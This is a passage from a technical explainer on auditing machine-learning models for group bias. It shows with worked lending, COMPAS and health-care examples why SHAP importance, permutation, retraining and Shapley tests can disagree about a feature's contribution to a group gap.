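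They searched four data sets, covering students, criminal defendants, bank customers and US census respondents, for subgroups defined by combinations of protected attributes, such as race and sex together. Using four measures of feature importance, their algorithm found subgroups with large disparities for every pairing of data set and measure. In about half the cases, combinations of attributes gave larger disparities than any single attribute did. The subgroups also tended to score differently on standard fairness measures, including the statistical parity gap.

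That last result supports using the measure to decide where to look, but Chang and colleagues say that a disparity in importance does not guarantee a disparity in fairness. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, the number of prior offences was much more important for a subgroup made up largely of Native American and African American men. The model's accuracy was only about 1% lower for that subgroup than for everyone, and its false positive rate was only about 1% higher.

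### Why a proxy needs association and influence

Two more properties are easy to mistake for a feature's contribution to a group gap. One is the feature's association with the protected attribute, which depends only on the data. The other is its influence on the model's predictions, which SHAP charts measure. A proxy normally needs both to affect the gap.

A feature associated with a group contributes nothing to the gap unless it influences the model's predictions. The census column that contains "husband" reveals many people's sex, but if a model ignores the column, shuffling it changes no predictions and so cannot change the gap. Auditors who look only for features that correlate with race or sex will therefore flag some that contribute nothing to the gap. Correlation with the model's decisions doesn't show whether the model uses a feature either. Datta and colleagues trained one income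 model with gender as a feature and one without. Gender's correlation with the predictions was 0.218 in the first model and 0.215 in the second, even though gender had no influence in the second.

A feature that is not associated with group membership usually affects both groups equally. The postcode penalty, for example, left the gap unchanged when the same share of each group lived in the postcode.

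A feature that correlates with group membership and strongly influences a model's predictions can either widen or narrow the gap between groups. In a model that Datta and colleagues trained to predict arrests, a person's history of drug use correlated with race and influenced the predictions more than any other feature. Shuffling it made the gap between racial groups about 8 percentage points larger, so it had been narrowing the gap. An auditor can use association and influence to choose which features to examine, but still has to measure each one's contribution.

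The rule that a feature needs its own association with group to contribute to the gap has an exception. Dutta and colleagues give an example, which contradicts the claim by Datta and colleagues that any feature with a high influence on the gap is a proxy. Suppose a college gives two tests that each award 1 point for high ability and 0 otherwise, and the first test also gives every member of group A an extra point. Half of each group has high ability, so the second score has no association with group. If the college admits everyone whose first score is higher than their second, it admits all of group A and nobody from group B, because subtracting the second score cancels out ability and leaves only the extra point.

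Shuffling the second test's scores across applicants changes the admission rates to 75% and 25%. The gap falls from 100 percentage points to 50, so the second test contributes 50 points, even though it is fair, by making the first test a more exact proxy. Checking each feature separately for association with group membership would not flag the second test.

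## Why an important feature can be fair and a minor one biased

When a score is a weighted sum of features, a feature's importance is the size of its weight times how much the feature varies among all applicants. Its contribution to the gap between groups' scores is its weight times the difference between the groups' averages for that feature. A feature can therefore be important but contribute nothing to the gap, or be minor but contribute most of it. A feature that contributes nothing is fair only in that narrow sense, and one that does contribute is not necessarily unjust.

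### The two formulas

In a weighted sum, a change in one feature moves the score by the same amount whatever the other features are. The order in which the SHAP calculation reveals the features therefore makes no difference, and the result is simple:

SHAP value of a feature = weight × (person's value − average value)

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves this for independent features. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, note that it also holds for correlated features if the software fills in unknown features with values from the whole population. The calculations below fill them in this way.

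Averaging these values as before, without signs for importance and by group for the contribution, gives both formulas:

importance = |weight| × average distance of the feature from its mean

contribution = weight × (group A's mean − group B's mean)

The average distance from the mean measures spread. For values that follow a bell curve, it is about 0.8 standard deviations, so ranking such features by |weight| × standard deviation gives the same order as ranking them by |weight| × average distance.

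The postcode with the 40-point penalty provides a check. The feature is 1 for residents and 0 for everyone else, with a weight of −40. One applicant in ten lives there, so the feature's average distance from its mean is 0.18 and its importance is 7.2 points. Residents make up 3.75% of group A and 35% of group B, so the contribution is −40 × (0.0375 − 0.35), or 12.5 points. Both figures match the earlier ones.

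The second formula comes from the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a method for studying wage gaps. Koh (2026) writes out the decomposition feature by feature in *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups*.

### One lender, two rankings

Suppose a lender scores equal numbers of applicants from groups A and B on five features. The "postcode" feature is the share of past borrowers in the applicant's postcode who repaid. The weights are in points per standard deviation, and group A's lead on a feature is its mean minus group B's, in standard deviations. Each feature follows a bell curve within each group.

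| Feature | Weight | Average absolute SHAP value | Group A's lead | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 31.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Income | 25 | 19.9 | 0.2 | +5.0 |
| Years in job | 12 | 9.6 | −0.3 | −3.6 |
| Length of credit file | 10 | 8.0 | 0.6 | +6.0 |
| Postcode | 8 | 6.5 | 1.2 | +9.6 |
| Total | | | | +17.0 |

Payment history contributes nothing to the 17-point gap, although it is the most important feature on the chart. The largest contribution, more than half of the gap, comes from postcode, which is the least important feature.

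Payment history typically moves a person's score by about 32 points, but it raises and lowers scores equally often in both groups, so the changes average out. Postcode moves scores much less, but because it raises the scores of 77% of group A and only 23% of group B, its effects add up to an advantage for group A.

The formulas also fit the simulation by Little and colleagues, in which the fairness scores picked out the two features whose averages differed between groups. All five features that affected the label had nearly equal weights, about 5 each, so the importance formula gives them similar importance. The group averages differed by one unit on two of the five, so the second formula predicts a contribution of about 5 points in size from each of those two and none from the other three. The agreement is useful support because Little and colleagues used retrained random forests, which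 are not weighted sums.

### From scores to approvals

The lender's decisions depend on the spread of the scores as well as their means. Suppose the lender approves the top half of applicants and the features are unrelated to each other within each group. The cutoff is then the overall average score, which is 8.5 points below group A's mean and 8.5 points above group B's.

The next step is to find the spread of scores within a group. A feature's variance within each group is 1 − d²/4, where d is group A's lead, because the rest of its variance lies between the groups. Multiplying by the squared weights and adding gives the variance of the score:

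40² + 25² × 0.99 + 12² × 0.9775 + 10² × 0.91 + 8² × 0.64 ≈ 2,491

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 49.9 points. Each group's mean is therefore 0.17 standard deviations from the cutoff, so the approval rates differ by about 13.5 percentage points.

The same calculation shows the effect of removing a feature. The lender gives everyone the average value of that feature, keeps the other weights and again approves the top half. Retraining the model instead would change the other weights too.

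| Model | Gap in mean scores | Standard deviation within groups | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five features | 17.0 | 49.9 | 13.5 |
| Without payment history | 17.0 | 29.9 | 22.4 |
| Without postcode | 7.4 | 49.5 | 6.0 |

Removing postcode cuts the approval gap by more than half. Removing payment history makes it much wider, even though the gap in mean scores stays the same. Payment history spreads out the scores in both groups, so a 17-point difference changes the outcome of fewer cases. Without it, the features that favour group A determine the outcome in more cases.

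Shuffling payment history would not reveal this. The shuffled values would be just as spread out and just as unrelated to group, so the approval gap would stay at 13.5 points. A contribution of zero in the shuffling test does not mean the lender could drop the feature without affecting approvals.

Payment history could also affect approvals if its spread differed between the groups, like the earlier feature that moved scores by 10 points in one group and 30 in the other. Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025), in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, measure this effect separately from the difference in means. Suppose payment history has a standard deviation of 0.8 in group A and 1.17 in group B. The approval gap then depends on the cutoff:

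- **High cutoff:** the lender approves only people who score at least 60 points above average. The approval gap is about 1 percentage point, compared with 6.6 if the spreads were equal, because more of group B has an exceptionally good payment history.
- **Low cutoff:** the lender rejects only people who score more than 60 points below average. The gap is about 12 points, compared with the same 6.6, because more of group B also has an exceptionally bad one.

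### How much a short bar can hide

Importance limits how much a feature can contribute to the gap in mean scores. Let p and q be the two groups' shares of the population, M the feature's average absolute SHAP value, and C its contribution to the gap.

1. The feature's SHAP values average zero over the whole population. If its mean SHAP values in the two groups are a and b, then pa + qb = 0.
2. The contribution is C = a − b. Solving the two equations gives a = qC and b = −pC.
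3. Within a group, the average absolute value is at least as large as the size of the average. So M is at least p|a| + q|b|, which equals pq|C| + pq|C|, or 2pq|C|.
4. Dividing by 2pq gives the limit:

|C| ≤ M / (2pq)

If M is zero, C must be zero too. But a feature with a very large M can still have a C of zero, as payment history does.

The limit is much looser when one group is small:

| Smaller group's share | Largest possible contribution |
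|---|---|
| 50% | 2 × importance |
| 20% | 3.1 × importance |
| 10% | 5.6 × importance |
| 5% | 10.5 × importance |
| 1% | 50.5 × importance |

A feature can reach the limit if, for example, the model uses it to take 40 points from every member of a 5% minority and nothing from anyone else. The average adjustment is −2, so the feature's SHAP value is −38 for the minority and +2 for everyone else. The average absolute value is only 3.8 points, which would be the shortest bar on the lender's chart, although the feature contributes 40 points to the gap. The average is small because 95% of the people in it have a SHAP value of only +2.

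Mougan and colleagues used simulated data to test a feature that should have zero importance. The feature correlated with group membership but had no effect on the label, so a well-trained model should not use it. They trained a second model to predict people's groups from the first model's SHAP values, and it did no better than chance, however strong the correlation was. When they gave the second model the features themselves, it could identify the groups, which would have wrongly suggested that the first model was biased.

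The guarantee covers only the feature's own contribution. If the lender's file had a column for sex with a weight of zero, that column would contribute nothing to the 17-point gap, but the other features would still produce it.

The guarantee also depends on the importance measure. The permutation test can give a score of zero to a feature that widens the gap. Suppose the groups mostly apply at different branches, so that 80% of group A and 20% of group B get even application numbers. In the model that adds 30 points for an even number and subtracts 30 for an odd one, the number then contributes 36 points to the gap. Its permutation importance is still about zero if it has no relation to repayment once the model has used the other features.

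The leave-one-out test has a similar weakness because, as Verdinelli and Wasserman warn, it gives identical features a score of zero. If the lender's file contained postcode twice, with a weight of 4 on each copy, each copy would score zero but still contribute 4.8 points to the gap.

### Small contributions that add up

Many minor features together can add more to the gap between groups than a major one. Suppose the lender adds 30 features about spending habits, each with a weight of 1 point, and group A leads by 0.5 standard deviations on each. Each feature has an average absolute SHAP value of 0.8 points, a fortieth of the figure for payment history, and adds half a point to the gap in mean scores. Together they raise that gap by 15 points, from 17 to 32. If the new features are also unrelated to the others within each group, the approval gap rises from 13.5 percentage points to 25.

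The effect is so large because the differences between groups all point the same way, while the differences between individuals partly cancel. People who score high on some of the 30 features usually score low on others, so the total across all 30 has a standard deviation of only 5.3 points within a group. The group means are 15 points apart. No single feature is a good guide to a person's group, but an auditor who knew only the total could guess the group correctly more than nine times in ten.

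An auditor can apply the limit to a whole set of features by adding up their bars. The 30 bars total about 24 points, so with equal groups the set could contribute at most 48, which is too loose a limit to show that the set contributes little bias. The auditor can get a tighter limit by adding up the 30 features' SHAP values for each person, then averaging the absolute totals. That average is 7.9 points, so the limit is 15.8, close to the actual contribution of 15.

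### Large contributions that cancel

Contributions with opposite signs can offset, and so hide, each other. In the census model from Amri-Jouidel and colleagues, marital status partly hid the effects of the other features. For the lender, years in job offsets 3.6 of the 20.6 points from the other features.

In an example from Mougan and colleagues, the contributions of two features cancel completely. The score is x₁ + x₂. In one group x₁ averages 2 and x₂ averages −2, and in the other group these averages are swapped. The features therefore contribute 4 points and −4 points to the gap in average scores. The scores have the same distribution in both groups, so no cutoff would produce an approval gap.

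The fairness of such a model is debatable. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* treats the process as discriminatory despite the equal outcomes, because some features favor a group while others disadvantage it. A lender could reply that it applies the same two weights to everyone. Either way, the equal outcomes depend on x₂. If the lender stopped using it, the groups' mean scores would differ by 4 points, compared with a standard deviation of about 1.2 in the old scores.

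The approval gap can also be large even when every feature's contribution is zero. Mougan and colleagues use the score x₁ − x₂, where each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Group B is everyone whose two values match, and group A is everyone else. Each feature has the same average in both groups, so both contributions are zero and the groups' mean scores are equal. But everyone in group B scores 0, while half of group A scores 1 and the other half −1. A lender with a cutoff of 0.5 would approve half of group A and nobody in group B.

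The general result behind these examples also appears in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), which concludes that checking features one at a time, as the SHAP article does, is neither necessary nor sufficient to establish statistical parity. This is correct for parity at every cutoff, but it does not apply to the gap in mean scores, because the contributions always add up to exactly that gap.

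That sum works only if each term keeps its sign. Tierny and colleagues square the differences between group means and give a formula with one term per feature, for features that are uncorrelated within each group. For the lender's mean scores, the terms are 23.0 for postcode, 9.0 for credit file, 6.3 for income and 3.2 for years in job. They add up to 41.5, but the squared gap is 8.5², or about 72. The formula leaves out the products of pairs of features, which can be nonzero even when the features are uncorrelated within groups. It also gives years in job a positive share of the unfairness, although that feature narrows the gap.

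### When the rankings agree

If importance is |weight| × standard deviation, the size of a feature's contribution is its importance multiplied by the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations. A less important feature therefore makes the larger contribution only if the ratio of its group difference to the other feature's is greater than the ratio of the other feature's importance to its own. Income is 2.5 times as important as the length of the credit file, but the groups differ three times as much on credit file, so credit file contributes more. Income is about twice as important as years in job, and the groups differ only 1.5 times as much on years in job, so income's contribution is larger in size.

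The ranking of features by importance therefore matches their ranking by size of contribution to the gap when the groups differ by the same nonzero number of standard deviations on every feature, or by more on the more important features. Training sets the weights to predict the label and doesn't enforce either condition. Even when the rankings match, the auditor needs the sign of each contribution to know which features widen the gap.

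The 2pq limit gives a weaker guarantee, but it can be applied without calculating the group difference for each minor feature. Once the lender's auditor knows that postcode contributes 9.6 points, they can rule out a larger contribution from any feature with an average absolute SHAP value below 4.8. They can skip those features when looking for the largest single contribution, but not when looking for a set of features whose contributions add up to a large total.

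### Scores that are not weighted sums

Many credit models are weighted sums only on a particular scale. Logistic regression, for example, uses a weighted sum of its features to get the log-odds of default, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of default and the chance of no default. Both formulas then hold for the gap in mean log-odds, but not exactly for the gap in mean probability.

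A slightly more flexible model gives each feature a curve instead of a weight and adds up the heights of the curves. The SHAP article's simulated lender used a model of this kind, built from decision trees that each split on a single feature. The same formulas apply, with the height of a feature's curve replacing its weight times its value. A feature is still guaranteed to contribute zero if its distribution is the same across groups, but equal averages are no longer enough, because high values may raise the model's output more than low values lower it.

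When features interact, a feature can contribute to the gap between groups even if its distribution is the same in both. The earlier model starts at 600 and adds 60 points for a high income, 20 for a long credit history and 40 more for having both. In an example with two groups of equal size, half the applicants in group A have both advantages and half have neither, while in group B half have only a high income and half have only a long history. Each advantage is equally common in both groups, but the mean score is 660 in group A and 640 in group B. SHAP assigns 10 points of the gap to each feature, although the difference-of-means formula would give zero for both.

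The limit on contributions also has to be loosened for some of these models. If features interact and are correlated across the whole population, the version of SHAP that fills in values from everyone can give a feature a nonzero average SHAP value. When it does, step 1 of the proof fails, and the limit becomes the importance divided by the smaller group's share. For a 5% minority, this raises the maximum from 10.5 to 20 times the importance.

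Koh instead handles interactions by switching features one at a time from group B's values to group A's and averaging over the possible orders. This requires pairing people across the groups, and Koh chooses the pairing that changes their values least. In the example above, two pairings change only one feature per person. Pairing people with the same income assigns the whole 20-point gap to credit history, while pairing people with the same history assigns it all to income. We cannot tell from the data which is right, because the gap comes from how the two features combine.

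## Why removing a feature is a poor test of its bias

A simple way to test a feature for bias is to delete it, retrain the model and see how much of the group gap disappears. Atif and Giudici, for example, score the features of lending models by how much removing each one changes a measure of fairness. The test shows what would happen if the lender stopped using the feature. It is a poor measure of what the feature contributes to the gap now, because the retrained model uses the remaining features differently and some gaps come from two features acting together.

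### How other features take over

The lender's score is a weighted sum, and weighted sums are usually trained by least squares, which chooses the weights that minimise squared loss. For a model trained this way, a short derivation gives the effect of removing a feature. The derivation's second step comes from a proof in *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019).

1. Use least squares to predict the feature from all the others. The feature is now the sum of a predicted part and a remainder, and the remainder is uncorrelated with every other feature.
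2. Delete the feature and retrain. The new model reproduces the predicted part by changing the weights of the other features. It cannot reproduce the remainder, because no other feature correlates with it.
3. Each person's new score is therefore the old score minus weight × remainder.
4. Average the scores within each group and subtract. The gap in mean scores falls by the weight times the group difference in the remainder:

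cut in the gap = weight × (group difference − predicted group difference)

The group difference is group A's mean for the feature minus group B's, and the predicted group difference is group A's mean for the predicted part minus group B's. The formula is exact for the people in the training data and should be close for similar applicants.

Take the postcode feature, which has a weight of 8 and a group difference of 1.2, and so contributes 9.6 points. Suppose the lender's file also records local house prices, on which group A leads by 1.2 standard deviations too. The model gives house prices a weight of zero, because they add nothing to the prediction of repayment once the postcode is known. But they are a good guide to the postcode feature, whose best prediction is 0.75 × house prices, with no help from the rest of the file. The predicted group difference is then 0.75 × 1.2, or 0.9:

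cut in the gap = 8 × (1.2 − 0.9) = 2.4 points

The other 7.2 points move to house prices, which get a weight of 6 in the retrained model, so the total gap falls only from 17 points to 14.6. An auditor who measured postcode's contribution by this drop would report only a quarter of it. In the lender's original file, which lacks house prices, the remaining features predict only 0.14 of the 1.2 group difference in postcode, and removing postcode would have cut the gap by 8.5 points. Postcode has the same weight and the same group difference in both files, so the test result depends heavily on what else the lender records.

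The test can also give a large result for a feature that contributes nothing to the gap. Payment history has a weight of 40 and the same average in both groups. Suppose each extra standard deviation in the length of a credit file predicts a third of a standard deviation in payment history. Group A leads by 0.6 on credit files, so the prediction gives it a lead of 0.2 in payment history, which it doesn't have. The cut is 40 × (0 − 0.2), or −8, so removal widens the gap by 8 points. The retrained model treats a short credit file as a sign of poor payment and no longer has the data showing that group B pays just as reliably.

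*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) describes the same process in models that assess applicants. If women do more public service and the model has no record of it, other features that differ by gender act as proxies for it, even when the labels are unbiased. Working models show similar effects. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) reports that retraining generally leads a model to select features correlated with the deleted one, and *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) found that features in crime-prediction models often rose sharply in importance after related features were removed.

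### Gaps that come from a pair of features

Suppose a lender asks applicants whether they live north of the river and whether they work north of it. Half of group A and half of group B answer yes to each question. Everyone in group A works on the side where they live, while everyone in group B crosses the river to work. If the lender's model approves people whose two answers match, it approves all of group A and nobody in group B.

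Each answer has the same distribution in both groups, yet shuffling either one removes the entire gap of 100 percentage points. When home addresses are shuffled, half of each group has matching answers, so the model approves 50% of each group. Retraining without one of the answers also removes the gap if past borrowers repaid exactly when their answers matched. In that case, the remaining answer doesn't help predict repayment, so the retrained model would treat everyone alike.

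Removing a feature can overstate or understate its contribution to bias. Removing either answer eliminates the entire 100-point gap, so this test would attribute 100 points to each answer, or 200 in total. With two identical copies of postcode, removing either copy changes nothing, so the test would attribute zero points to each, even though together they contribute 9.6. Shapley averaging avoids both errors by averaging each feature's contribution over the orders in which features can be added. One answer alone produces no gap and adding the second produces all of it, so each answer gets 100 points in one order and zero in the other, for an average of 50.

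Removing one of a pair of features can even increase discrimination. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) simulated a case in which the label depends mainly on whether two features match. They match for 75% of one group and 80% of the other, so the groups' outcomes are similar. Each feature on its own, however, differs greatly between the groups. Deleting one feature and retraining raised the paper's measure of discrimination from 14.0% to 24.8%, because the remaining feature still differed between the groups and the model no longer had the other feature to offset it.

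### Removing the protected attribute

When the deleted feature is the protected attribute, coded 1 for one group and 0 for the other, the group difference is 1. The predicted difference is R², the share of the attribute's variance explained by the other features. Removing the attribute therefore cuts the gap by its weight × (1 − R²).

Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, gives an invented example with ten workers. Employers pay 1,000 a month plus 100 for each year of education, and pay immigrants 500 less. The five natives average 6.6 years of education and the five immigrants 4, so education contributes 260 to the pay gap and ethnicity contributes 500. When an analyst fits a model without ethnicity, the weight on education rises from 100 to 128. The R² between education and ethnicity is about 0.146, so the predicted gap falls by 427 instead of 500, from 760 to 333.

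Removing the attribute more than halves the total gap in this example, so Žliobaitė's conclusion that removal is likely to amplify discrimination is too strong. But education now adds 73 more to the gap than it should. Žliobaitė instead proposes training the model with ethnicity and then replacing the ethnicity term with a constant, which leaves education's weight at 100 and the gap at 260.

In that example, the weight on the protected attribute reflects prejudice. In other models it corrects an error, and removing it can harm the group the removal is meant to protect. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, studied COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, which are calculated without using sex. Among people with a score of 7, fewer than 50% of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men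 with a 5, and this two-point difference persisted across the range of scores. A judge who detained everyone above a fixed score would detain some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend.

A removal test would miss this harm. In a least-squares risk score, adding sex would lower women's scores and raise men's, which widens the gap in mean scores. Removing it narrows the gap, which would count as an improvement under the test. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women, and in *State v. Loomis* (2016) its Supreme Court accepted the practice in sentencing because it makes the scores more accurate. Loomis challenged the practice on due process grounds, so the court did not decide whether it violates equal protection.

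The argument for keeping the attribute also depends on the labels. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences. A model with race as a feature could learn that difference in policing and treat it as a difference in behaviour.

Leaving out protected attributes can also help one group and hurt another. Coots, Nyarko and colleagues (2025), in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, studied 79,251 personal loans from a US online lending platform. The platform withheld its risk score, so they trained their own model on the platform's features, without race or sex. The model overestimated women's risk of default and underestimated that of Black borrowers. The loans showed the same pattern. At any given interest rate, women defaulted less often than men, and Black borrowers more often than White borrowers.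 Coots and colleagues estimate that adding both attributes would raise women's approval rate by about 1.5 percentage points and lower that of Black applicants by about 3. US law does not allow a lender to make that change. The estimates are approximate because the platform had to infer race and sex.

The removal formula understates how much can change when a lender also redesigns its features. *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending* (Ovchinnikov, 2022) describes simulations of three legal regimes, in which lenders may use gender in their models, may collect but not use it, or may do neither. Banning its use led to significantly more gender discrimination and slightly lower profits. The abstract of the underlying study, *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, attributes the result in simpler statistical models to the omitted variable,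 as in the salary example. In machine-learning models, the result arose because the training procedure built and selected different features when gender was absent.

A different harm can arise when a developer keeps sex out of a model but requires equal outcomes. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, simulated 2,000 job candidates. Past employers had hired only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. Women also had longer hair on average, but hair length was irrelevant to hiring. They then trained a model to equalise the hiring rates, using sex during training but not as an input to the finished model. The model met the target largely by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and hired several long-haired men whose experience alone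 would not have qualified them.

Deleting sex would not have caused this by itself, because using hair length would not make a model more accurate. The harm came from also imposing a target that the model could meet only by inferring people's sex. Lipton and colleagues found the same effect in about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme, after changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections to simulate past bias. Imposing the target turned 43 admissions into rejections. Five of the 43 were women whose other features resembled those of male applicants. A separate cutoff for each sex would have selected the best-rated people in each group, but it uses sex openly, and whether that is legal is disputed.

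### Which test to use

The tests disagree because they answer different questions. For the examples above, they assign these contributions to a single feature:

| Feature | Shuffle | Retrain | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode, with house prices on file | 9.6 | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| One of two identical copies of postcode | 4.8 | 0 | 4.8 |
| One of the two answers about the river | 100 | 100 | 50 |

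The first two rows are in points of the mean score and the third is in percentage points of the approval rate. The values in the Shapley column were calculated by filling in unknown features with values from the whole population.

**Shuffling** a feature shows how much of the gap depends on the existing model's use of it. Because shuffling leaves the model unchanged, it suits an auditor judging decisions a lender has already made. However, it creates unrealistic records. Hooker and Mentch note that shuffling pregnancy status in a model that also includes gender would test pregnant men as often as pregnant women. In their simulation, five features had equal true effects, but two had a correlation of 0.9 and the other three were independent. Random forests and neural networks made the correlated pair look more important, because shuffling made these models extrapolate to combinations absent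 from their training data. Linear models ranked all five correctly. The simulation measured importance for accuracy, but a group gap calculated from the same altered records would be no more reliable.

Drawing only plausible replacement values, as in the conditional permutation test, avoids impossible applicants but measures something different. Someone in an expensive area is given another good postcode, so the replacements preserve the part of the group difference that the other features predict. For a weighted sum, the gap then falls by 2.4 points, the same as after retraining. The auditor of a flexible model therefore has to choose between a figure that relies partly on impossible applicants and one that leaves out whatever the other features can predict.

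Retraining the model without a feature shows what would happen if the lender stopped using it. This is the right test before a lender changes its model, provided the auditor repeats the lender's whole procedure, including feature selection. If retraining reduces the bias only slightly, that is a reason to doubt that removing the feature will help, but the feature may still have contributed to bias in past decisions.

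Shapley values are useful when a report has to account for every point of the gap, or when the gap comes from features acting together. Verdinelli and Wasserman object that the formula's rules were meant for players in a game. They argue that it is not obvious why importance should add up across features that interact, or why results from small, inaccurate models should count towards a feature's share. They made both points about accuracy, but the points also apply to group gaps.

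A more general objection is that any split among correlated features is partly a convention. Consider a model with only postcode and house prices, where house prices again have a weight of zero. The Shapley method in the table gives postcode all 9.6 points. Another version retrains the model for each set of features, so that, as *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) explains for accuracy, the Shapley value becomes a weighted average of leave-one-out results:

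- **Postcode:** adds 9.6 points when it comes first and 2.4 when it comes second, for an average of 6.
- **House prices:** add 7.2 points when they come first and nothing when they come second, for an average of 3.6.

Both versions add up to 9.6, and no further data could show which is correct. Verdinelli and Wasserman quote other statisticians who say that "there is no ground truth for variable importance".

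The objection is weaker when the question is about one model. If house prices have a weight of zero, changing them changes nobody's score, so they contribute nothing in that model under any convention about correlated data. The 3.6 points measure what house prices could contribute in other models. For the two answers about the river, the objection holds even for a single model. The even split comes from a rule that treats features symmetrically, and nothing in the model is a reason to blame one answer more than the other.

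The tests give much more similar results for groups of features. If an auditor shuffles postcode and house prices together, deletes both, or adds up their Shapley values, the result is 9.6 points each time. For the two answers about the river, it is always 100. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing correlated features jointly, and Little and colleagues suggest shuffling them together. Verdinelli and Wasserman describe building the group by starting with one feature, adding whichever other feature correlates with it most, recalculating, and repeating. An auditor can do the same with the group gap, although the result may go down as well as up because some added features narrow the gap.

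Most features in a lender's file correlate to some degree, so the group of correlated features may grow to include much of the model. A joint figure also mixes inputs that a lender can easily defend with ones that it can't. And a regulator may ask about a single input, as Massachusetts did about the cohort default rate. If the question concerns loans the lender has already refused, the auditor should shuffle that input alone and report separately what retraining would change.

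## When a contribution to a group gap counts as bias

A bias-inducing feature is one that widens a group gap which there is reason to call unfair. To get from "postcode adds 9.6 points to the gap" to "postcode makes this model biased", an auditor has to accept four premises:

1. The feature widens the gap.
2. This gap is the right one to measure.
3. The label records what it is supposed to record.
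4. Nothing justifies the feature's effect.

Shuffling, retraining and Shapley values test only whether the feature widens the gap. Judging the other premises requires facts about the world and some moral judgement. A model can also be unfair when there is no gap, as when a college admits the high scorers of one group and the low scorers of the other.

### The choice of gap

Suppose a lender's model has a single feature that always equals the label, which is 1 for people who will repay and 0 for people who won't. The model approves everyone with a 1. Groups A and B are the same size, and 60% of A and 40% of B will repay.

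- **Statistical parity gap:** 60 − 40 = 20 percentage points. After shuffling, the model approves 50% of each group, so the feature contributes all 20 points.
- **Equal opportunity gap:** the model approves every repayer in both groups, so the gap is zero. After shuffling, it approves half the repayers in each group, so the gap is still zero and the feature contributes nothing.

A feature can even close one gap while opening the other. Suppose a third of group A's repayers have a second mortgage, nobody else does, and the lender also starts to reject anyone who has one. The approval rate is now 40% in both groups, so the statistical parity gap is gone. But the lender approves only 67% of group A's repayers, compared with 100% of group B's.

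Hertweck and Heitz, in *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making*, argue that the choice between group fairness measures needs a moral justification, not a technical one. In their view, a lender has reason to equalise approval rates if unjust circumstances caused the groups' features to differ and equalising would not harm the disadvantaged group. Philosophers disagree about which circumstances are unjust. Some object to any inequality that comes from brute luck, such as the wealth of one's parents, while others accept such inequalities under certain conditions.

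The equal opportunity gap suits people who think a lender owes equal treatment only to applicants who would repay. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, object that discrimination can affect who repays. If employers refuse to hire people with a disability, some of those people will default because they have no wage. The equal opportunity gap excludes them because it covers only applicants who would repay.

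### A faulty label

The best-known example of a faulty label comes from a commercial model that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the model at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The model's features came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments if their scores were above the 97th percentile.

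The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the model's label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients with similar scores:

| Measure | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

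The model predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Cost understated Black patients' needs because they received less care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Possible reasons include poor transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

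To estimate the harm, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

No score for individual features would have located this fault. An importance chart would have shown which features predict cost, and the model predicted cost well. Splitting the statistical parity gap among the features would have been misleading, because that gap favoured Black patients. They were 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those selected, so the model selected them about 1.6 times as often as White patients. The split would have credited some features with helping Black patients, although the model gave them less help than their health warranted. Measuring the gap among people with the same label would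 not have helped either. This compares patients with equal costs, so a sick person who received little care would have counted as someone who needed little.

An auditor who already suspected the label could have compared equally sick patients and split that gap by feature. Much of it might have fallen on past costs. But the same features gave very different results when Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on other labels:

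| Label | Black share of the highest-risk patients |
|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Switching to a label that combined health with cost, without removing any features, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

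A faulty label can also hide a feature that is at fault. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an employer who has always scored applicants by adding their coding and aptitude test scores, where the aptitude test gives every man an extra point. A model that perfectly reproduces these totals gives the same score to men and women who had the same past total. Any gap that compares people with the same label is therefore zero, even though men average a point more because of the aptitude test. Likewise, the lender's perfect feature would have no equal opportunity gap no matter how biased the label was, so a zero gap is reassuring only if the label is sound.

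### Exempt and non-exempt gaps

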